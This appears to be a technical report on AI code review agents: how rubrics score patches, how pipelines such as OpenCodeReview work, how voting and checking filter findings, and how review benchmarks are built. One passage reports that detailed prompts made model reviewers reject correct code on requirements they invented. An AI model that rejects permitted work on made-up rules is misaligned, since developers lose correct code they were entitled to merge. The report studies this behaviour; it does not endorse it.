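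Even consistent answers can be wrong, and the judge sometimes scored equivalent patches differently. In one Django task, four patches made the same effective change to a default setting and no other changes, but three scored 0.76 and one scored 0.24.

A score of 0.8 means that the patch appears to satisfy 80% of the weighted criteria, not that it has an 80% chance of working. The validation supports the order of the scores within a task but not the distances between them. It covers only Python projects and mostly small fixes, with a median of seven changed lines in the official solution, and the models may have seen some of those solutions in training. Scoring doesn't involve running the code, so a high score doesn't guarantee that the code runs. One patch to Astropy, an astronomy library, scored 0.943 even though it contained a badly formed line that caused an error as soon as a program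 tried to load the code.

### Scoring the order export

The rubric below applies the formula to the order export. Its weights add up to 20.

| Criterion | Weight | First version | After two fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects visitors who have not logged in | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Refuses a request for an account that the user does not own | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Returns one row for each order in the account | 3 | 1 | 1 |
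| Keeps user input separate from the text of database commands | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Sends a fixed number of queries, however many orders there are | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Avoids reading the billing module's private tables | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Returns only the header row when there are no orders | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Includes tests for the new endpoint | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Leaves unrelated files alone | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Score** | **20** | **13/20 = 0.65** | **17/20 = 0.85** |

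Suppose the shop merges anything that scores at least 0.8, so the first version fails. The author model then replaces the loop with a single query and gets the payment status from one of the billing module's public functions. The score rises to 0.85 and the shop merges the code, which still lets any customer download a stranger's orders. If the model had fixed only the ownership check, the code would have scored 16/20, or 0.80, so the rubric ranks the slow version below the one that leaks customers' data.

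Different weights wouldn't solve the problem in general. Failing one criterion of weight w lowers the score by w divided by the total weight. With a pass mark of 0.8, failing a single criterion of weight 3 is enough to reject a patch only if the total weight is below 15. Sonnet 4.5's rubrics averaged more than 20 criteria. If the average weight were 2, the total would be about 40, and a patch that failed only one must-have criterion would still score above 0.92.

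Raising the pass mark would reject too much good code. Gerek and colleagues scored the official, human-written fixes for their 500 tasks, and the average was 0.814. Only a quarter scored above 0.957, and 47 scored below 0.5.

### Criteria that block on their own

The usual remedy is to make some criteria blocking. The change must satisfy every one of them, and the score matters only once it has:

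accept if every blocking criterion is met and S ≥ pass mark

If the ownership check were a blocking criterion, the shop would reject both versions in the table. They could still earn partial credit on the other criteria.

The REVIEW.md file influences what the reviewer looks for and how it labels the result, but writing "this must block" in it doesn't stop a merge, because Anthropic's service always reports a neutral result to GitHub, whatever it finds. A team that wants to block merges has to add its own automatic step outside the model, which reads the number of findings at each severity level and fails if any are Important. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026) makes the general point that an instruction in a project file is only a preference, because the model may not follow it, whereas a permission rule is an enforced control.

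False alarms do more harm when a criterion is blocking, because a wrong answer stops correct code instead of lowering its score by a few points. If a judge wrongly fails each blocking criterion 2% of the time, independently, five such criteria would stop about 10% of correct changes. The rarer real defects are, the larger the share of rejections that are mistakes. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) tested six model reviewers on short, self-contained functions. When the prompt asked for a verdict, an explanation and a fix, 34.7% of rejections would be of correct code if one program in ten were defective, and 12.1% if three in ten were. Both figures use the more favourable of two ways of labelling the programs.

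The same study suggests two ways to reduce false alarms. Asking for the verdict alone produced fewer of them than also asking for an explanation and a fix, so it may be better to leave both out of an automatic gate. Repeating the review also reversed 28 of 167 rejections of correct programs. The remaining 139 were rejected again, so a team still needs a person who can overrule a rejection.

### Do criteria help reviewers find more?

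A rubric makes reviews easier to compare, but it doesn't necessarily help the reviewer find more defects. The clearest experiment on this is *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022), which asked 150 people, most of them professional developers, to review a 160-line Java change that handled user registration. The change contained two security defects. It wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file when a database command failed, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break.

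The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. They gave one group no special instructions and asked the other three to look for security problems. Two of those three also had to work through a checklist. One checklist had 22 items adapted from a widely used industry guide. The other had seven, all relevant to this change, including items that pointed to both defects.

| Instructions | Participants | Found the logged password | Found the use of MD5 |
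|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The same, plus 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The same, plus 7-item checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

Asking for a security review raised the odds of finding a defect about eightfold. Neither checklist made a significant further difference. Several people who missed MD5 despite having a checklist said they hadn't known it was weak, and a checklist can't supply that knowledge. Language models can identify MD5 as weak, so they might make better use of a checklist.

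The most direct test on recent models found no benefit either. Kwon compared a structured review protocol with the one-sentence request, using Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5. The protocol listed four areas to check (design, security, interfaces and maintainability) and had the reviewer challenge its own findings in a second pass. Across 184 runs on files with 16 known defects, plus some repaired files as controls, the protocol's detection rate was 7.3 percentage points lower when partial matches counted (95% interval: 1.0 to 14.6 lower). When only full matches counted, it was 6.3 points lower, which chance could explain. Using Opus instead of Haiku raised the full-match rate by 16.7 points.

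Kwon, who developed the protocol, had reported an advantage for it in an earlier trial with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The protocol fully identified two of eight defects, and the short request fully identified none. Both reviews took place in the same session, and the grader knew which was which. In a repeat with separate sessions and blind grading, the protocol scored 6 out of 24 and the short request scored 5.

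The protocol was about 54 kilobytes long, and its length may have caused the harm. Anthropic warns that a long REVIEW.md dilutes the rules that matter most. A rubric with ten short criteria might do better than Kwon's protocol, but this experiment can't show that.

Peng and colleagues' results suggest that the way a reviewer receives the criteria affects how many defects it finds. They tested models on programs from Huawei, 345 with security defects and 337 without. When they added a list of the relevant defect types to a single prompt, recall fell from 41.3% to 30.8% for Qwen 2.5 and from 47.3% to 43.9% for DeepSeek R1. They then gave each type of defect its own sequence of prompts, 38 in all, and used a simple analysis of the code to skip those that couldn't apply. For instance, a program that never allocates memory can't leak it. With this design, Qwen 2.5's recall rose to 62.7%. Senior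 developers wrote the prompts, so their knowledge must account for some of the gain. Both models are now old, and a current one may handle a list better.

*Improving LLM-Based Go Code Review through Issue-List Generation and Context Augmentation* (2026) found that giving the model a list of defect types helped slightly, but far less than letting it report several possible issues. Removing the defect types from the prompt lowered the main exact-match score by 0.80 percentage points, while having the model report only the main issue lowered it by 4.93 points.

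Detailed instructions can also make a reviewer too strict. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that more complex prompts tended to make models more likely to reject code. In one comparison on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, wrong rejections of correct programs rose from 43 to 120, while wrong acceptances fell from 4 to 0. The reviewer based some of the rejections on requirements it had invented. A team might accept more wrong rejections in exchange for fewer wrong acceptances when the code handles payments, but probably not when it produces an internal report.

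On this evidence, a team shouldn't expect a rubric alone to make its review agent find more defects. Telling the reviewer what kind of problem to look for takes little effort and worked very well with human reviewers. There is better evidence for using a stronger model, giving it access to the repository and asking about each defect separately than for adding more criteria to the rubric.

### Criteria that ask too much, and defects that no criterion names

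An over-specified criterion rejects correct code for taking a different approach from the one the rubric's author had in mind. The rubric in the Matplotlib example also had this fault. It required the patch to set a particular variable in a particular function before another call, although a programmer could have fixed the crash in other ways. For the order export, "adds up the totals with a SQL JOIN" would be over-specified, while "sends a fixed number of queries" allows any solution that stays fast.

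The same rubric can contain both good and over-specified criteria. In another Django task, a patch passed all the tests but broke how some queries grouped their results, and one criterion caught this. Other criteria required the mechanism used in the official fix, and the judge also marked some behaviour as missing that the patch had kept. The patch scored 0.083 and the official fix 0.958. The patch deserved a lower score than the official fix, but these scores greatly exaggerate the difference.

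Gerek and colleagues told their agent to avoid over-specified criteria, but this only partly worked. Their rubrics distinguished passing patches from failing ones better when the passing patch resembled the official fix (0.872) than when it didn't (0.763). Over-specified criteria would produce that pattern, but so could the models' memory of the official fixes. An obvious precaution is to have people edit the criteria before use. Gerek and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model judge agreed less well with human raters when it used an unedited rubric.

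Omissions are harder to spot, because a missing criterion doesn't lower the score. If nobody had thought of the billing table, the order export's rubric would have a total weight of 18 and the first version would score 13/18, or 0.72 instead of 0.65. If the rubric had left out all three defects, the score would be a perfect 13/13. That could easily happen if whoever wrote the rubric saw only the original request, since a request for a spreadsheet of orders is unlikely to mention ownership checks, query counts or private tables. Rereading the rubric might not reveal the gap. To measure how much a rubric omits, Gerek and colleagues suggest asking experts to list a task's requirements independently and comparing the lists, but they have not yet done this.

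An open request can catch a defect that no criterion names, but it won't always. One file in Kwon's study was a set of instructions for an AI agent. A human tester noticed that it seemed to break off mid-section, that its code blocks were formatted inconsistently and that some commands contained unfilled placeholders. In the repeat trial, neither the structured protocol nor the short request found any of these problems in any run.

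The review products combine the two approaches. Anthropic's service looks for bugs that would break the running program even when the repository has no REVIEW.md, and Qodo applies the file's rules along with its own standard checks. When the review misses a defect, the team can add a criterion for it. The shop would probably add one about private tables after the first customer complained that a paid order showed up as unpaid.

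## How a review agent works, from code change to posted comment

A criterion about private tables helps only if the review agent applies it to the right files. The agent also has to find the relevant code outside the diff, look for defects, discard false findings and decide which of the rest are worth showing to a developer. Some tools leave most of these decisions to the model, and others make them in ordinary code.

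OpenCodeReview, from the Chinese technology company Alibaba, does some of each. The paper *OpenCodeReview* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, August 2026) describes the system's steps in enough detail to follow the order export through them.

### Choosing files and criteria

Suppose the pull request contains the export endpoint, its tests, a file of sample orders that the tests load, and a new logo. OpenCodeReview filters these files without using a model. It drops binary files such as the logo, applies any include or exclude patterns the team has set, and removes unsupported file types, generated code and test fixtures (prepared data such as the sample orders). It also drops any file whose diff would take up more than 80% of the model's context window, the amount of text the model can process at once, so the largest rewrites of a file get no review.

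A review tool should list the files it skipped, because a developer who sees no comments on a file may assume that it is clean. Copilot lists them under "Files not reviewed", with reasons for the exclusions, according to GitHub's release notes *Copilot code review* (6 November 2026).

OpenCodeReview then matches each remaining file to a rule, a written checklist for that kind of file. It looks for a rule in the review request, then the repository, then the user's own settings, and finally its built-in defaults. A team's rule replaces the built-in one unless the team chooses to merge them, so if the shop adds a rule about private tables without merging it, it loses the built-in checks for those files.

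### Reading beyond the diff

Each file gets its own agent, and the agents work in parallel. An agent starts with its file's diff, the matching rule, the names of the other changed files and any background the user supplied. It then alternates between reasoning and using a tool, for up to 30 rounds. The tools let it read up to 500 lines of a file at a time, find files by name, search the repository for text and open the diff of another changed file, but they don't let it run the code.

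For the order export, a search for `account_id` would lead the agent outside the diff to the neighbouring endpoints, which call a function that confirms ownership of the account. A search for `billing_ledger` would lead it to the billing module, also outside the diff, where a note might mark the table as private.

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025), from the team behind OpenAI's coding agent Codex, reports that GPT-5 caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms when it could search the repository and run code. With only the diff, it still found many serious problems but also raised many false alarms. OpenAI added both abilities together, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from running the code.

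Everything an agent opens takes up space in its context window. When the window is 60% full, OpenCodeReview starts summarising the middle of the conversation in the background, and at 80% it forces a summary. Any detail the summary omits is lost unless the agent looks it up again. Using one agent per file keeps each conversation shorter, but each agent may comment only on its own file, and none is responsible for the whole change. If one file drops a permission check because another is supposed to add it, someone has to open both diffs to notice that neither has it.

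### Checking, placing and merging findings

Suppose the agent reviewing the endpoint reports five defects, including the three real ones. The fourth and fifth are wrong. The fourth is that visitors can download orders without logging in. The fifth is that an order with no items will show its total as "None", but the shop's checkout code, in another file, rejects empty orders.

OpenCodeReview gives the findings and the diff to a separate call to the same model, which can only delete findings. This checker should delete the fourth finding, because the login check is in the diff. It should keep the fifth and the three real findings, because nothing in the diff rules them out and the first agent may have seen evidence elsewhere. If the tool can't read the checker's reply, it keeps every finding.

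Li, Zhuang and colleagues withhold the rest of the repository from the checker so that it doesn't inherit the first agent's reasoning. Copilot's checker can open other files, so it could read the checkout code and drop the fifth finding as well. It could also misread that code and drop a real defect, which is less likely with a checker that needs direct proof.

A finding also has to appear next to the right code. OpenCodeReview has the agent quote the lines it means, then searches for them in the diff. If they aren't there, it searches the whole file, and if that also fails, it asks a model to locate them.

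Several findings may describe the same problem, especially when several reviewers have read the same change. GitHub explained in March 2026 that Copilot combines repeated instances of the same error into one comment and attaches comments to a range of lines instead of a single line. Two findings about the same line can describe different defects, so merging them needs some care. Ranking the findings by severity then puts the leak of customers' orders above the slow loop.

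When the author model pushes a fix, the review agent may run again. On later reviews of a pull request, Copilot hides findings unrelated to the latest changes, according to the same November notes from GitHub. This spares developers new comments on code they have already been through, but it could also hide a real defect that the first review missed.

### Fixed pipelines and free agents

A fixed pipeline makes the same decisions in the same order every time, while an agent working freely chooses which files to open, what to look for and when to stop. OpenCodeReview fixes the choice of files and criteria, the size of each tool's output and the final check, but lets the model investigate freely in between. Li, Zhuang and colleagues compared it with the built-in review commands of Codex and Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, which leave more decisions to the model.

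The comparison used AACR-Bench, a collection of 200 pull requests in ten programming languages. Its ground truth is 1,505 expert-checked review comments, and an LLM judge decided which of the tools' findings matched them. Each row of the table compares two tools running the same model, with OpenCodeReview's figure first.

| Model | Compared with | Precision | Recall | F1 | Tokens per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
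| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Code | 33.9% / 7.2% | 20.0% / 28.9% | 25.1% / 11.6% | 0.39m / 5.66m |
| Qwen3.7-Max | Claude Code | 25.2% / 8.2% | 18.3% / 23.4% | 21.2% / 12.2% | 0.63m / 5.15m |
| GLM-5.1 | Claude Code | 28.9% / 8.4% | 15.7% / 20.8% | 20.4% / 11.9% | 0.74m / 4.04m |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Claude Code | 30.6% / 8.3% | 12.7% / 16.1% | 17.9% / 10.9% | 0.39m / 5.45m |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 37.8% / 15.9% | 11.7% / 12.7% | 17.9% / 14.1% | 0.35m / 2.06m |
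| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 32.1% / 27.8% | 15.5% / 4.9% | 21.0% / 8.4% | 0.42m / 0.53m |

OpenCodeReview had a higher F1 than Claude Code with every model and used far fewer tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). With Opus 4.6, its average review took under a minute and a half, compared with 13 minutes for Claude Code.

However, Claude Code found more of the known defects than OpenCodeReview in all five comparisons. With Opus 4.6, it found 435 and OpenCodeReview found 301, but it posted 5,980 comments instead of 889, or about 38 more comments for each extra defect. Few developers would accept that, but a team reviewing payment code might if it had another way to filter the comments. OpenCodeReview still scores higher with all five models when recall is counted as twice as important as precision (F-beta with beta = 2), though with Opus 4.8 its lead is only 13.6% to 13.2%.

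Codex, by contrast, posted only 266 comments on the 200 pull requests and missed 95% of the known defects, though its precision was not far below OpenCodeReview's. Free agents can therefore behave quite differently from one another, and the instructions inside each command probably matter as much as the freedom.

The researchers credit the final check for OpenCodeReview's precision, but they didn't test the tool with the check or any other part removed. The check deletes only comments that the diff contradicts, so it seems unlikely to explain the difference between 30 comments per pull request and four. Several of the researchers also helped create AACR-Bench, so an independent test would be useful. All the models tested are older than Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6, and Claude Code's F1 was already closer to OpenCodeReview's with Opus 4.8 than with Opus 4.6.

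### One agent for all criteria, or one for each

OpenCodeReview divides the work by file. Another approach is to divide it by criterion, with one agent looking for security defects, another for slow code, and so on. Each agent can then focus on one criterion instead of splitting its attention across a long list. But this multiplies the compute needed, because every agent has to read the change.

*When Single Agent Is Enough* (Li, Dam and Ahmed, November 2026) tested whether specialist agents are worth using. The starting point was Hydra Reviewer, an existing system with 18 agents, one for each aspect of code quality. Each agent writes a comment, checks that the comment concerns its own aspect, and cleans it up. After these 54 steps, three per agent, another model call combines the results into a final summary. The single-agent version puts all 18 sets of instructions into one prompt.

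They also built a second pair of systems that could use tools, including a defect predictor, a detector of poorly structured code and a style checker. In one, a single agent had all the tools, while in the other, each agent had one of the specialist tools and the agents decided among themselves which should act next.

In both comparisons, the single agent did about as well as the group or better at writing review comments and at revising code in response to them. Every system ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Current models handle long instructions better, which should help the single agent, but they also use tools and coordinate better, which could help the group.

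The researchers' scoring method matters more. They had LLM judges rate each comment for qualities such as clarity, relevance and accuracy, rather than comparing it with human comments, which are often flawed. A review can do well on all of these qualities and still miss a serious defect, so the scores are weak evidence of recall. Recall did rise when Peng and colleagues used separate prompts, written by senior developers, for each type of security defect. The two results are compatible if a separate agent is worth using only when it has knowledge or questions that a general reviewer lacks.

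### Voting on findings

Several reviewers can also perform the same task on the same change. Each will miss defects and raise false alarms, but if the reviewers make different errors, comparing their findings can filter out some of those errors.

Take four independent reviewers. Each flags any given real defect with a probability of 0.5 and any given false one with a probability of 0.1. If the tool posts whatever at least two of them flag, then:

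- real defect posted: 1 − 0.5⁴ − 4 × 0.5⁴ ≈ 69%
- false defect posted: 1 − 0.9⁴ − 4 × 0.1 × 0.9³ ≈ 5%

The vote does better than a single reviewer on both measures. The table shows other thresholds for a set of changes with 10 real defects and 40 places where a reviewer might raise a false alarm.

| Rule | Real defects posted | False ones posted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, no vote | 50% | 10% | 56% |
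| At least 1 of 4 | 94% | 34% | 41% |
| At least 2 of 4 | 69% | 5% | 77% |
| At least 3 of 4 | 31% | 0.4% | 95% |
| All 4 | 6% | 0.01% | 99% |

Real reviewers do worse than this, partly because their errors are correlated. Defects also vary in difficulty. Suppose half of the real defects are easy and half are hard, and each reviewer has a 90% chance of catching an easy one and a 10% chance of catching a hard one. Each reviewer still catches 50% on average, but the two-vote rule now posts only 52% of the real defects instead of 69%. It posts nearly all of the easy ones but discards most of the hard ones, which rarely get a second vote. In Stone's record of one team's reviews, a two-vote rule would have discarded more than half of the confirmed defects, because no second model had found them.

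The alternative is to keep every finding and have another model check each one. Three reviewers like those in the example would together flag 88% of the real defects and 27% of the false ones. The quality of the review then depends on how well the checker tells real defects from false ones. This takes more work than counting votes, but a defect that only one reviewer noticed can still reach the developer.

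### Copilot's three tiers

GitHub's Copilot uses both methods. Pogorelec described its three tiers in December 2026:

| Tier | Reviewers | Filter | Median cost | Median time | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lite | 4 | Vote | $0.19 | About 4 minutes | 57% |
| Balanced | 3 | Another model checks the findings | $1.18 | About 4 minutes | 61% |
| Max | 8, across three models | Another model checks and combines the findings | $7.90 | 12 minutes | 67% |

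Balanced had the highest precision of the three, at 75%. Balanced and Lite each left just over one finding per review, and Max left about two. GitHub intends Lite for checks while work is in progress and Max for a final check before merging.

Moving from Lite to Balanced costs about 25 cents per review for each percentage point of recall gained, and moving from Balanced to Max costs about $1.12. The second figure is less certain because GitHub tested Lite and Balanced on 1.4 million pull requests, including ones from outside the company, but tested Max on 30,000 internal reviews at GitHub and its parent company, Microsoft. Some of the difference in recall between Balanced and Max could come from the code reviewed.

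Costs vary widely around these medians. GitHub's documentation estimates 5 cents to $1 for a typical Lite review and 25 cents to $5 for a Balanced one, depending mainly on the size of the pull request and the length of the team's instructions. In later release notes, *Copilot code review* (17 November 2026), GitHub introduced an Adaptive setting that chooses the effort for each pull request, so that routine changes get only a quick pass. This setting may give only a quick pass to a short change that looks routine but leaks data, as the order export does.

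GitHub also tested whether combining models from different companies is worthwhile. It used ReviewBench, its own benchmark of 219 open-source changes, introduced in October (Zhou and Carderera de Diego, 2026). With a budget of $3 per review, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 together caught 66.2% of critical bugs, while the best arrangement using only one model caught 61.3%.

This is better evidence for mixing than the studies by Song and Stone, because both arrangements had the same budget. The one-model version could spend its budget on repeat reviews, and separate runs of a model find different bugs. Mixing found about five more critical bugs in every hundred, which is a modest gain. A team that already pays for several runs of one model could switch some of them to another company's model at little or no extra cost.

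### When a comment is worth posting

After merging and checking, a review agent may still have findings that it is unsure about or that hardly matter. Trębacz and colleagues weigh the expected benefit of a finding against its expected cost:

expected value = p × B − V − (1 − p) × F

Here p is the probability that the finding is right, B is the cost it saves if it is, V is the cost of having a person verify it, and F is the further damage from a false alarm, such as lost trust. A comment is worth posting if the result is positive, which means that

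p > (V + F) / (B + F)

Suppose verifying a comment takes five minutes and a false alarm does additional harm equivalent to losing ten minutes. The table applies the rule to four findings, using invented figures for the time each would save.

| Finding | Time saved if right | Post if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| Customers can download strangers' orders | 40 hours | 0.6% |
| The number of queries grows with the number of orders | 2 hours | 12% |
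| A misleading variable name | 20 minutes | 50% |
| A spelling mistake in a comment | 2 minutes | Never |

The spelling mistake isn't worth reporting even when the reviewer is certain of it, because checking the comment takes more time than the mistake would ever waste. Trębacz and colleagues make the same point about typos in a personal research notebook. By the same formula, a suspected data leak is worth posting at a probability of just 0.6%. That would mean about 160 false alarms for every real leak, and developers would stop reading the comments long before the real one appeared. Each false alarm does more damage than the last, so a fixed value for F works only while false alarms are rare. The reviewer also needs a reasonable estimate of p, but models are often confident when they are wrong.

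OpenAI chose to miss some defects in exchange for fewer false alarms, reasoning that developers switch off or ignore a noisy tool. Teams can shift that balance through the task's instructions or an instruction file in the repository, anywhere from reporting only breakages that are both certain and critical to reporting as much as possible. A clean review may therefore leave out possible defects that the agent flagged internally but that fell below the reporting threshold. OpenAI warns that teams could come to treat a clean review as a guarantee.

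OpenAI also uses a model to check code while training its code-writing models. This checker can be oversensitive because no developer has to read its false alarms, and it may also have extra information about the task. The reviewer that developers use every day has to infer what they intended, often from an incomplete description. OpenAI therefore trains that reviewer as a separate task.

### How OpenAI's reviewer did in use

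OpenAI's figures date from late 2025, when the reviewer ran on GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. By October it was handling more than 100,000 outside pull requests a day, and more than 80% of reactions to its comments were positive. Inside OpenAI, where it reviews every pull request, authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. This rate doesn't measure precision, because an author may leave a real but minor defect alone, and an author who passes comments straight to Codex may act on a false comment.

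The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex had written entirely in OpenAI's cloud service. Authors acted on 46% of those comments, compared with 53% for comments on human-written pull requests. OpenAI says the reviewer is similarly effective on both, but acknowledges that the two groups may differ in other ways.

In a controlled test, OpenAI measured how many known defects GPT-5.1-Codex could find again with different amounts of computation. An earlier reviewer had found these defects and people had confirmed them. Even with a small fraction of the computation the author model had used, GPT-5.1-Codex found a large share of the serious ones. But its recall was consistently lower on Codex's code than on human-written code, and it fell faster on Codex's code as computation was reduced. The author and the reviewer were the same underlying model with different tasks, so shared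 blind spots could explain the gap. Codex's remaining defects may also be harder to find. Because the test contained only known defects, it couldn't show whether more computation helped the reviewer find new ones.

### Anthropic's Code Review and Claude Ship

When Anthropic launched Code Review in March 2026, it put more computation into each review. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports that the amount of code per engineer at Anthropic had grown by 200% in a year, and that customers said many pull requests were being skimmed rather than read closely. The service sends a team of agents to every pull request and favours depth over speed. According to daily.dev, a news site for developers, the agents search for bugs in parallel, verify the findings to remove false alarms and rank the rest by severity. The service puts more effort into larger and more complex changes.

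An average review took about 20 minutes, and TechInformed put the price at $15 to $25 per review. The lower figure is nearly twice the median cost of a review on Copilot's Max tier nine months later. A team that merges 100 pull requests a week would pay at least $1,500 a week, compared with about $120 on Copilot's Balanced tier.

InfoQ (2026) reported that the share of Anthropic's own pull requests receiving substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company adopted the system. The system reported issues in 84% of the company's pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines, with an average of 7.5 issues, and in 31% of those with fewer than 50 changed lines, with an average of 0.5.

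Large changes produced fewer findings for their size, averaging fewer than 7.5 issues per 1,000 changed lines, compared with more than 10 for small changes. Large changes may contain more repetitive code with little to criticise, or the agents may miss more in them. The rise from 16% to 54% measures how much more feedback engineers received, not how many defects they avoided.

Anthropic's engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect, but precision may be below 99% because engineers can ignore a bad comment without marking it. The figure also isn't comparable with GitHub's 75%, which measures how many comments pointed to real issues, or OpenAI's 52.7%, which counts changes to the code.

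Code Review leaves the decision to approve a pull request to people. Claude Ship, which Anthropic released in beta in November 2026, can make some of those decisions. According to Anthropic's *Claude Ship* page, it reviews pull requests, handles the fixes and applies the team's approval policy. *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes it as a suite of agents.

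To approve a change, an agent must give an overall verdict, and the Claude models in Cuadron and Gupta's test accepted most of the wrong code they saw. The risk therefore depends on which changes the shop's policy lets Claude approve. A mistake would do little harm if the policy covered only spelling corrections on help pages, but if it also covered new endpoints, Claude could approve the order export with the leak still in it.

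## What counts as a caught defect

The published share of defects that AI review agents catch ranges from under 10% to over 80%. Google's review product, Gemini Code Assist, found 8.1% of the known defects in a test from November 2026, while Greptile, a competitor, found 82% in a test it designed and ran itself. Much of the gap comes from differences between the tests, though one product may well be better than the other.

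Recall is the share of a benchmark's listed defects that a reviewer catches, so the same review can score differently depending on how the list was made. Suppose a review agent reads the order export and reports only the slow loop. Its recall is 33% if the benchmark lists all three defects. It is 100% if the list came from the comments of a colleague who also noticed only the slow loop, and zero if the list came from bugs that customers reported later and the only report so far is about the leaked orders.

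### Comments that human reviewers left

Open-source projects keep years of review comments, so researchers can compile a ground truth without paying anyone to look for defects. Much of the material is useless for this, because reviewers also ask questions, say thank you and argue about taste. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Code Review Agent Benchmark*, describe how they turned such comments into c-CRAB, a benchmark whose answers are tests that a computer can run. They began with 1,313 comments on 671 pull requests from an existing dataset, which Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *CodeFuse-CR-Bench*, had compiled from Python projects, and then narrowed them down:

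1. GPT-5.2 removed comments that no test could check, which left 595.
2. GPT-5.2 wrote a test for each remaining comment. The test had to fail on the code as submitted and pass on the code as later corrected. This worked for 481 comments.
3. A coding agent, Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6, received each human comment without the test and tried to fix the code. If the test still failed, the researchers dropped the comment.

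The researchers kept only 234 comments on 184 pull requests, 18% of the original number. To score a review tool, they give its comments to the same coding agent, let the agent revise the code, and then run the tests. They identify the tools in the March 2026 set-up by product, not by underlying model.

| Tool | Comments per pull request | Passed, tests that run the code | Passed, tests that inspect its text | Passed, all tests |
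|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 7.3 | 38.1% | 30.7% | 32.1% |
| Devin Review | 7.3 | 31.0% | 23.4% | 24.8% |
| PR-Agent | 2.8 | 38.1% | 19.8% | 23.1% |
| Codex | 1.8 | 38.1% | 16.1% | 20.1% |

At least one of the four tools led to a pass on 97 of the 234 tests (41.5%). The paper compares this with 100% for human reviewers, but that score was guaranteed because the third step had already removed every comment that failed to produce a fix.

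Most of the tests (82%) inspect the text of the program instead of running it, and a test of this kind may accept only one fix. In one pull request to PostHog, an analytics program, a developer limited a field to 200 characters. The human reviewer asked for a field type with no limit. Claude Code noticed the same problem and suggested raising the limit to 400 or documenting it. The test checked for the unlimited type, so Claude Code's finding counted as a miss. The human's fix was better, but a team that wants to know whether its reviewer notices defects would count this as a catch. Three of the four tools tied on the tests that run the code, and Claude Code's lead over PR-Agent and Codex comes entirely from the tests that inspect the text.

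A tool can also score low on c-CRAB while making useful comments. Two of the researchers read 92 of the tools' comments on six pull requests and judged 84% of them useful. The tools had mostly reported different issues from the ones the human reviewers raised. The sample is small, and the two judges had built the benchmark, but the result fits with a general weakness of human comments as a ground truth. They leave out defects that the reviewer missed, or noticed but didn't write down, and a tool that reports one of these defects gets no credit.

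Other benchmarks of this type give similar scores. In Kumar's *SWE-PRBench* (2026), eight of the leading models of March 2026 saw only the diffs of 350 pull requests and found 15% to 31% of the issues that humans had flagged. SWR-Bench, by Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2025), uses 1,000 hand-checked pull requests. The best system tested on it, a review tool running Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an F1 of 19.4%, though that model was more than a year old by late 2026.

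A company can build a benchmark from its own reviews. Hollon (2026), in *Evaluating code review agents with ReviewBench*, explains how LangChain, which makes tools for building AI agents, took comments that trusted reviewers had left in its own repository and rewrote them as concrete issues. (GitHub has an unrelated benchmark also called ReviewBench.) Scores on LangChain's benchmark are weak evidence of how well an agent would review anyone else's code, but LangChain wanted a reviewer that met its own standards, and no public benchmark included them.

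### Defects planted in good code

Instead of searching for defects, a researcher can take a change that seems sound, insert a known defect and check whether the reviewer notices. For the order export, that would mean deleting the line that confirms ownership of the account from a version that has it. Song's 150 errors in Claude's work were inserted this way, and so were the defects in the largest of the vendors' tests. According to Qodo's *AI code review benchmarks*, the company modified 100 real, merged pull requests from eight repositories in seven languages and inserted 580 issues, which people then validated. Some were bugs, and others broke the repository's own written rules. Qodo put those rules in a file that every tool could read and ran seven tools on their default settings.

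Researchers who plant defects know exactly what they inserted and where. They can also choose the mix, so that rare but serious kinds of defect appear often enough to measure. But the original change may already contain a defect that nobody has noticed, and a reviewer that reports it may be marked down for a false alarm.

The larger doubt is whether planted defects resemble real ones. DeepSource's *Every AI code review vendor benchmarks itself, and wins* objects that a language model invented Qodo's bugs and another model judged the findings, with no evidence that the bugs are as varied or subtle as those developers write. DeepSource sells a competing tool, but Qodo concedes much the same point in its list of limitations. A deleted check leaves a visible gap in code that otherwise follows a pattern. When a model omits an ownership check while writing the code, the endpoint, tests and documentation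 are likely to be consistent without it, which makes the omission harder to spot. The density of defects is also unusual, at almost six inserted issues per pull request.

Models may also have seen a test's answers before taking it. Security teams often test reviewers on programs made deliberately vulnerable for security training, such as OWASP Juice Shop. In *Your AI code reviewer may have already seen the answers*, Harloff (2026) notes that these programs and their published solutions have been online for about a decade, so models have probably read them. Harloff, a founder of the security company Dam Secure, cites a private test in which recall on unseen bugs was as low as 32.5%. That figure comes from a vendor, but the concern applies to any benchmark built from public code.

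### Bugs traced back from later fixes

When a project fixes a bug, the fix shows which lines were wrong. The project's history shows which earlier pull request wrote those lines, and researchers can then ask a review agent to review that pull request as if it were new. In *CR-Bench-v2*, published in November 2026, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) did this with SWE-bench, the source of the tasks in the rubric experiments:

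1. Claude Opus 4.5 read each fix and discarded bugs that nobody could have inferred from the code change.
2. The command `git blame`, which lists the last change to each line of a file, identified where the faulty lines came from.
3. The researchers kept a bug only if all of those lines led back to a single pull request.

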